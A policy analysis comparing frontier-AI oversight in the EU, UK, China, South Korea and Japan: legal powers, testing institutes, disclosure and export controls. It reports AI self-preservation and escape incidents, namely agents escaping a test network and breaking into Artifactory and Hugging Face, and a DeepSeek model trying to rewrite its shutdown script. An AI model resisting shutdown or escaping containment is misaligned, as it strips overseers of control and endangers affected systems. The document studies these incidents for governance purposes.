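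Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. In about four months, it has used its power to ask questions, but there is no public sign that it has used its powers to evaluate, restrict or fine.

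### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, as the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents.

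Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would mean very little if everything before the sale were exempt.

Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which models were involved. If a model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, the exemption seems not to apply, because it covers only what happens before a model goes on sale. If nobody outside the company could use the model, the companies have the better argument. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and applying it to an escape from a simulated network would stretch its meaning.

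The exemption also affects incident reporting. If the takeover of Artifactory that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had to report it to the AI Office by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the exemption applied, OpenAI may not have had to report the takeover.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The Act gives independent scientists a formal way to press the AI Office for action. The European Commission has appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities. They serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

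Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must state the facts and the reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the members must support it, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

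The AI Office may then request information, evaluate the model or take other measures, but it doesn't have to. An alert is therefore weaker than an order, though an official who ignored one would have to explain why if the model later caused harm. Requiring the Office to answer each alert in writing would make the panel considerably stronger. Collecting 31 votes could also be slow when a model is due for release within days, so the panel might let a small group issue a provisional alert for the others to confirm.

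The panel has so far helped in less formal ways. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider on its behalf, a right few scientific advisers to governments have.

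### A small staff and the developers' own tests

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is enough for two teams of 15, which would leave about 40% of models untested in the earlier staffing example. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but someone must still choose the tests and judge the results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

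The Act reduces the AI Office's workload by making providers do most of the testing. The Office reads their reports and evaluates a model itself only on one of the grounds in the Act. But officials who rely on a company's report may not learn about a danger that the company failed to look for. The Office would do better to test a few of the strongest models itself every year, whether or not their documents looked suspicious. The Act probably allows this, because investigating systemic risk is a separate ground for an evaluation.

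The Commission's access to models before release is less certain. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The AI Act's article on evaluations doesn't exclude unreleased models, but the exemption for pre-release testing and development gives a provider grounds to refuse. A company can also launch a model in the United States first. The Commission has little power over the model until someone supplies it for use in the EU, though attackers could already be using it against Europeans.

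The duty to notify the Commission early helps a little, because officials should know which models are coming and can ask for voluntary access.

### What the public can see

The Act, the Code and the list of powers are public, so a company in any country can find out what the EU expects. The public learns much less about particular models. Under the Code, providers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full reports go to the AI Office in confidence. California's law requires large developers to publish considerably more.

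The Commission is cautious about what it publishes. According to Cornelißen, in September it would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. It also has no clear duty to publish even the date, method and overall finding of an evaluation.

Industry insiders can pass on information more easily than the public can get it. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

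### National security and Germany's institute

The Act leaves national security to the member states. The AI Office can test how well a model answers questions about viruses or hacking, but national agencies hold the most sensitive knowledge about weapons and hostile states. The EU's founding treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The AI Office therefore has legal access to models but no guarantee of seeing what the agencies know, and the agencies can't use the Act to get access to the models.

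Germany's AI Security Institute is one national answer to this problem. It can work with German security agencies more easily than an office in Brussels can. But the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, so the institute can't use the Act to demand access to a model, fine a provider or stop a release. To examine an unreleased model, it needs the developer's agreement or a separate basis in German law.

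If every large member state built its own institute, developers would face several requests for access to the same model, and the institutes would compete for the same experts. It would be better for the AI Office to obtain access and appoint cleared specialists from national institutes to run the classified tests. The Act already allows the Office to appoint independent experts, but member states would have to agree in advance not to suppress the experts' findings.

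### The six requirements

| Requirement | In writing | In practice | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | A regulation that no single government can cancel | The duties and powers for these models took effect on schedule | Strong |
| Coverage | A presumption above 10^25 operations, plus designation | Doubtful for internal testing and models not yet sold in Europe | Good |
| Mandate | The Commission alone supervises these models | One clear authority, but a political one that also promotes AI | Fair |
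| Testing | Broad rights of access, and duties on providers to test | A small unit that relies mainly on providers' reports | Fair |
| Disclosure | Detailed reports to the AI Office, summaries for the public | Published rules, but little about particular models | Fair |
| Bounded power to restrict | Public powers, a right to be heard and court review | No known restriction so far | Fair |

The EU's clearest advantage over the United States is its legal basis. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. They could have weakened the rules for frontier models at the same time, but only by a public vote, which is more protection than the American testers had.

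The AI Office's mandate is weaker than it looks because the office is legally part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements with the United States, where most of the leading developers are, and the AI Office itself helps European AI companies find customers. Its officials may therefore hesitate to fine an American company during a trade dispute, or be lenient with a European one. Moving enforcement to a separate agency would help, but it would require new legislation and probably take years.

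Providers are better protected when the Commission restricts a model than they were under the American export-control letter of June 2026. They have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks, including the right to written reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond (Springlex, 2024). In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The EU's courts can review the decision and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But the Act sets no expiry date for restrictions, so a provider might have to go to court to end one that was no longer necessary.

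## The United Kingdom: a respected tester without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the strongest testing teams of any government but no legal power over developers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has wide legal powers and a small evaluation unit. British officials can't use the EU's AI Act because Britain has left the EU.

### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. AISI's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. The government asked it to test advanced models, do safety research, and pass information between developers, governments and researchers. The government also ruled out certifying any model as safe, a sensible limit because companies would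 have advertised the certificate.

The original plan for testing included social harms such as bias. On 14 February 2025 the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, according to a note on the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It still does some broader work. In June 2026, for example, it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

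AISI is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants who answer to ministers. It started in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as a committee chair's letter to him shows (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). A prime minister can reorganise departments without a new law, and could move or close AISI in the same way.

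AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. It is now several times the size of its American counterpart, CAISI. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for cyber defence, frontier AI testing, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI's share is unclear.

AISI works closely with the security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI also works with the defence ministry's research laboratory, and with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Britain has therefore given civilian testers help from people with access to classified information without putting an intelligence agency in charge of the tests.

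### Why developers cooperate

Developers give AISI access to their models by agreement. Microsoft announced one such agreement in May 2026, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. In July, Narayan told Parliament that the institute already had pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports.

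This access can go beyond what an ordinary customer gets. For example, AISI tested OpenAI's two Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. In return, the testers find weaknesses that developers can fix before customers or attackers notice them. NIST (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described specific security improvements they had made after CAISI tested their systems in partnership with AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

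They also credit it with bringing top technical talent into government for less than companies pay. The work is probably a large part of the attraction, since few employers other than the developers can offer engineers unreleased models to attack. Hiring some early leaders from the developers also helped. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, had worked at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. But the pace is hard on staff, and City AM reported in September that several had been signed off work with stress.

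AISI publishes test results for named models, much of its testing software, and reports on wider trends. It holds back material that it can't share safely, which presumably includes jailbreaks that still work and test questions about weapons. No law requires it to report on every test, so outsiders can't tell how often it has found a serious problem in private or whether a developer ignored its advice. AISI can also publish late. Its cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks after OpenAI's own report on the model.

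British ministers have had less reason than American ones to silence their testers. Most of the models are American, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a British company, and AISI's reputation is one of Britain's main sources of influence over AI. But a minister could order a pause in publishing like the one the White House imposed on CAISI.

### Washington asks to go first

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official explained that the developers were American companies and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model" (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, City AM).

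Anthropic had apparently complied already. It gave early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute had not received the model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get these models either.

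| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Apparently not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, for a four-day test |

The American policy fits Executive Order 14409 if officials count a foreign institute as a trusted partner. But it could easily leave AISI no time to test a model before release, which would happen if the American review took the full 30 days and the developer launched the next day. Even a four-day British test would require the Americans to finish by day 26 or let AISI start before they had finished.

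On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI without getting into trouble (relayed in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan. A month later AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI therefore had access to both Astra models in its December report before they were released, one before the dispute became public and the other after the reversal.

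The interruption seems to have lasted weeks, and it did little visible damage to AISI's testing. But British officials both lost and regained their access through private decisions in Washington. It is unclear whether they have since received Mythos 5.1, or whether American agencies still expect to see every model first.

### Would a right of access have helped?

The best case for a statute is in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety. Ritchie adds in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but can't make it do so.

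A British right of access would probably have helped in September. The US government's request had no known legal force, so a developer legally required to give AISI access would have had good reason to refuse it. But the US government could have responded with a binding order. An export-control letter like the one in June would cover British civil servants too. A developer could then have obeyed both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain, and AISI would still not have seen it.

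A statute would therefore work against a reluctant developer or an informal American request, but not against a determined American government. The statute's force would depend on how much a company wanted to sell in Britain. Google DeepMind would find it harder to avoid than most developers, because its headquarters are in London.

Defenders of the current approach think AISI gets more access through goodwill than it would through a legal right. A statute has to list what the developer must hand over, and company lawyers tend to treat that list as the most they should provide. With a legal right to test "the model", AISI might get only the version that customers use, whereas it has obtained versions with safeguards off under the current approach.

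This is plausible, and the fixes companies made after the joint British and American tests support it. But those companies chose to cooperate, so their fixes don't show what would happen if a company refused. Voluntary cooperation also has limits, as the EU's AI Office found when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed too little about their agents.

Parliament could keep most of the benefits of both approaches by giving AISI a right of access that it uses only when an agreement fails. The law would list the versions and records that testers can demand, and a separate body would impose any penalty. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into a regulator with enforcement powers instead. That would be simpler, but it would make engineers more guarded with the people testing their models.

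### Promises of a British bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later described a bill the government was preparing on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. By December 2026 ministers had not introduced one.

Pressure for AI legislation grew after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to risk, and stop developers from passing their liability on to customers.

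The committee is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, in cases such as facial recognition and sexualised deepfakes. These are serious problems, but a bill designed around them could leave AISI without legal powers. A single regulator responsible for both these problems and security risks would also have to divide its experts between subjects as different as police cameras and biological weapons.

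The business committee's November report deals more directly with security risks. It identifies ten things missing from British law, including statutory access to models, controls on internal use, mandatory incident reports, stronger safeguards before developers publish weights, and a power to halt deployment. It also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty could cover dangers nobody had listed in advance, but developers would need guidance on how much prevention was enough.

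In a September letter to that committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Relying on them makes sense for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because health regulators already supervise hospitals, but it helps little with a model that could assist a biological attack, since no British regulator supervises its developer for that risk.

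The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the bill closest to becoming law, would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. Butcher reports plans to tighten the rules on AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. These duties mostly fall on the organisations that attackers target. If a developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a British power company, the power company would have to report the attack, but the developer apparently would not have to report the escape.

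### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement before a British AI law. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would have four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
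- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

At Burnham's request, AISI published a letter it had sent him the day before. In it, AISI warned that there is no known method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), AISI also reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

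Britain has a reasonable case for starting with international rules, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and a strict British law might persuade them to launch elsewhere first. The G20 includes both countries, but Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain's plan needs the support of both. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. Since the G20 works by consensus, a text that he and China's leaders both accept may be too vague to bind anyone.

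The timetable is also slow given the urgency of the warning. Burnham is aiming for agreement at a summit in November 2027, though he accepts that governments may need safeguards sooner. If ministers waited for the summit before introducing a bill, it would probably not become law until late 2028 or 2029, and Britain must hold an election by August 2029.

Britain could make parts of the compact law immediately. Frontier developers already have to report some incidents to California, so sending a similar report to the British government would take little extra work. Britain would also be in a better position to ask other countries to require incident reporting and independent checks if its own law did so.

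Ministers may hesitate to legislate because AISI's access depends on American goodwill. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. If a law angered the US government, Britain could lose both that role and early access to models. The September episode gave ministers good reason to fear this, though there is no direct evidence that the fear has delayed a bill.

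### The six requirements

| Requirement | In writing | In practice | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Government policy, with no statute | AISI has survived a change of governing party | Weak |
| Coverage | No legal definition of the models or developers | The leading American models, with gaps, and some open ones | Weak |
| Mandate | AISI tests and advises, and does not regulate | A clear job for the testers, but nobody supervises developers | Fair |
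| Testing | Voluntary agreements | Expert staff and deep access, which Washington can interrupt | Good |
| Disclosure | Developers have no specific duty to report to AISI or the public | AISI publishes detailed results when it chooses | Fair |
| Bounded power to restrict | No dedicated power | Ministers can ask a developer to wait | Very weak |

AISI has been more stable than CAISI, although neither has a statute. Conservative and Labour governments have both supported it, though Labour narrowed its focus. That support could end quickly if a future government wanted to save money or avoid a quarrel with Washington. A short act could make AISI permanent, give it a right of access and require it to publish the main findings of each test, without settling the wider argument about regulating AI.

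The mandate also needs stronger rules on conflicts of interest. In September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a state agency that funds research. AISI's testers, who aren't involved in Clifford's case, could also face conflicts of interest because they depend on developers for access and could later work for them.

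The lack of a power to restrict models matters most if AISI finds something alarming. Suppose it learned a week before launch that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It could warn the developer, ministers and allied governments, and the developer might well agree to wait. If the developer refused, ministers would have no obvious way to stop the launch. Export controls like those the United States used in June would be little help, because they govern what leaves a country, and the model would most likely be running on computers in America.

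## China, South Korea and Japan: three further arrangements

Chinese officials, unlike British ministers, could stop a dangerous model from launching, at least as a service for the Chinese public, because companies must register any such service that could sway public opinion. South Korea's AI law puts duties on developers of the largest models but delays the fines, and Japan's AI law has no penalties.

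### Who has to register in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other agencies in 2023. The measures are based on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, according to Digital Policy Alert's English translation.

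If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and register it. Such a service can't lawfully open to the public until it is registered, so registration is a form of prior approval. By 30 June 2025 the national regulator had registered 439 services, according to MLex (2025). Local offices had recorded another 233 applications built on already registered models.

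Whether a service has to register depends on its influence, not its abilities. A popular but mediocre chatbot has to register, but a model that is excellent at hacking may not have to if its developer uses it only internally.

### What the assessment tests for

Companies and officials work from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it supports registration, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

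The translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks in five groups. These are content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The standard reaches security risks only at the edges:

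| Security risk | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | No test of hacking ability, though providers must watch for attacks on their own service |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No separate category, though some questions could come under terrorism or illegal content |
| Theft of the model | Separate environments for training and running it, and checks for backdoors |
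| Loss of control | No test |

A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. That threshold would be far too lenient for weapons, though it may be reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk. If a bank of 2,000 had 50 questions about terrorism, a model could answer all 50 dangerously and still score 97.5%.

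The standard has some good features. Providers must also prepare 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The second set catches a model that passes the safety test by refusing everything. Providers must update the questions at least once a month. But after a major update, the company does its own reassessment of the model, and CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive industry.

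The regulator publishes the names of registered services but doesn't appear to publish test results or its reasons for rejecting a service, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

### Published weights and export controls

The Chinese government has so far let companies publish the weights of very capable models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the government could have stopped them by legal or other means, and concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissent will change this policy, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason to change it.

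China also has strategic reasons for openness. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models. It also lets the Chinese government, banks and armed forces run the models offline on secret data, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

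Chinese scholars have nevertheless proposed limits. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Companies would only have to register releases of basic technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would mostly keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing weights that someone could use to work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon. By early July the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

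Some of this became policy on 16 October. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad or license them for use there. They must name the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. Technology that is already public is exempt.

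China's commerce ministry gave more reasons in public than is usual for Chinese AI policy. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the ministry wants to keep AI under human control and stop malicious groups from getting tools to attack critical infrastructure. Its revised export catalogue would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology that helps find software flaws. The effect depends largely on whether officials apply these entries to general-purpose models, since a good coding model can both produce malicious code and help find software flaws.

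The draft treats hosted models in almost the opposite way to the American letter of June, which required a licence for foreign users. The Chinese ministry says that access through a website, an app or a programming interface is not an export of the model's technology, but that installing a restricted model on servers abroad is. This distinction is defensible because a developer can still watch a hosted model and switch it off. It is harder to defend the plan to give automatic licences to companies that want to publish AI technology, including weights, because publication is irreversible and would still get some of the lightest treatment under the draft.

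An account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration evidently didn't take long, but the announcement didn't indicate what, if anything, officials had checked.

### Frameworks and testers for frontier risks

China's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The revised version covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance and doesn't require models to be tested before release.

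The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, have written a more specific Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. DeepSeek drew on the red lines in the framework's second version for its own policy, which it summarised publicly on 3 December. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the main change is that the company will decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so a model that is safe enough to host may stay closed.

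DeepSeek will compare each model it considers publishing with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. This comparison makes sense for a single release, because a model that gives attackers nothing new does little extra harm. But the baseline moves with every release, so a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could lead to a dangerous one.

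A recent test by Concordia AI shows why approval to host a model should be separate from approval to publish its weights. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. The 12% figure matters most for the hosted service. For publication, the relevant figure is 40%, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters.

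The public record is too thin to judge the state's own testing of frontier risks. Several Chinese institutions, including the Shanghai laboratory, formed a China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is unclear whether any member can demand an unreleased model, or whether a bad result would stop a launch. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a benchmark for large models, but the concerns it names are data leaks and false answers, not weapons or loss of control.

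Chinese companies also publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of the 857 were probably too weak to pose a security risk, and companies may have tested others in private. Even so, a foreign government assessing the risk from a new Chinese model will usually have to test it itself.

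### The promised Chinese law

China still has no national law specifically on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. In March the justice minister had promised only to speed up research on AI legislation.

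Life-cycle standards could fill the largest gap in the present system, which mostly concerns what a finished service tells the public. They could cover theft during training, for example, or a model's behaviour in internal use. Wang also said that developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and that officials would regularly review the rules and revise outdated provisions, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products under looser rules. These plans are sensible, but the government has not published a text or a date, so it is too early to know who would receive the incident reports or what would happen to a developer that hid an incident.

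### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree that fills in the details. Its three main parts are transparency rules, duties for AI in sensitive uses, and safety requirements for frontier models (Eichen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025, so it is doubtful that South Korea's safety requirements were a world first, as officials claimed (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

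South Korea's frontier rules cover "high-performance" AI systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Operators may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report their actions to the government, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The law doesn't list weapons, hacking or loss of control by name, so developers have more freedom to decide which risks to examine than they do under the EU's Code of Practice.

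The threshold has the same weakness as the American one. It would cover GPT-6 Astra, on Epoch AI's estimate, but miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. South Korea can correct this more easily than the United States could under the FRONTIER Act, because the number is in the decree, which the government can change without a vote in parliament.

The compute threshold is separate from the rules on sensitive uses, so a hospital system built on a very large model could fall under both, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out. This is reasonable in principle, since misdiagnosis and biological weapons call for different checks, but the company may have to describe the same model twice.

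In December 2025 South Korea's science ministry refused to suspend the AI law's duties, but it promised flexible enforcement and a temporary pause in fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). A grace period was fair because companies had less than a month after the announcement before the law took effect.

AlgeriaTech reports that the pause lasts until 22 January 2027 and that the ministry can still inspect companies, demand data, order corrections and suspend a service that it considers a threat to safety. The maximum fine for refusing an inspection or ignoring a corrective order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is about a week's salary for one good engineer on Thomas's estimate of what AI companies pay. The end of the grace period will therefore change little for a large developer. The threat of losing the Korean market matters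 much more, but it is unclear how readily the ministry would use it against an American company.

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis, which the British and American testing bodies lack, but this does not by itself give it a right of access to models. Little is public about its work on frontier models, including whether it has examined any before release, which versions it received and whether a developer changed anything as a result.

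### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, mainly to get more people to develop and use AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as a response to low investment and slow adoption, with strict rules and penalties deliberately left out. In the government's English version, published by Japanese Law Translation, universities and research institutes are "to endeavor positively to research and develop" AI.

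Japanese law requires companies that use AI to cooperate with government measures. If they don't, officials can give them guidance and advice, and may publish information about the case, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The law does not impose fines. The International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* goes further and says that the law creates no enforceable duties, though its provisions on transparency and safety may lead to firmer rules later.

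Guidance can work well in Japan, where companies have long worked with ministries through it and a public rebuke may drive away customers. It is less likely to work on the developers that matter most for security risks. An American laboratory with a model ready for launch has little reason to delay on a Japanese ministry's advice, unless it has large Japanese customers who would object if it went ahead.

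Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister, coordinates policy. According to Morrison Foerster, an AI Safety Institute founded in February 2024 inside a government IT agency develops evaluation methods, standards and guidance. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, reports a goal of expanding the institute towards 200 staff, about the size of its British counterpart. That would be a serious commitment, but the institute would still need developers' consent to test unreleased models. As in South Korea, public information is too limited to show how often developers consent.

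### The six requirements

| Requirement | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Fair: binding measures, but no AI statute | Good: a statute, with technical details in a decree | Fair: a statute with little binding content |
| Coverage | Weak: depends on public influence, not dangerous abilities | Fair: a compute threshold that misses efficient models | Weak: no category for frontier models |
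| Mandate | Weak: several agencies, with no clear lead on security risks | Fair: one main ministry, which also promotes AI | Fair: clear coordination, but no supervisor |
| Testing | Compulsory for content, unclear for security risks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Disclosure | Very weak: few results or reasons | Weak: reports to the ministry, little for the public | Weak: officials may publish, but developers have few duties |
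| Bounded power to restrict | Weak: strong power with few visible limits | Fair: suspension orders, but a tiny fine for ignoring corrective orders | Very weak: advice and publicity |

China has the strongest control over what its own public can use, but outsiders can tell little from the rules about how officials would treat a model with dangerous abilities. Its mandate is weak because responsibility is divided among agencies. The internet regulator registers services, the commerce ministry controls exports, and the planning agency announces new legislation. A new law could make one of them responsible for security risks.

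South Korea has the best legal design of the three. Its main weakness on mandate is that the science ministry both promotes and supervises the AI industry, the combination that led the US Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Moving supervision to another body would be easier now than after the ministry has built up its staff.

The differences in power would matter if officials learned, a week before launch, that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Chinese officials could keep a hosted service off the domestic market and probably persuade a Chinese developer not to publish the weights. But China's required tests might never have revealed the danger. The Korean ministry could suspend the service in South Korea once it opened. Japanese officials could advise the developer to wait and, if it refused, tell the public.
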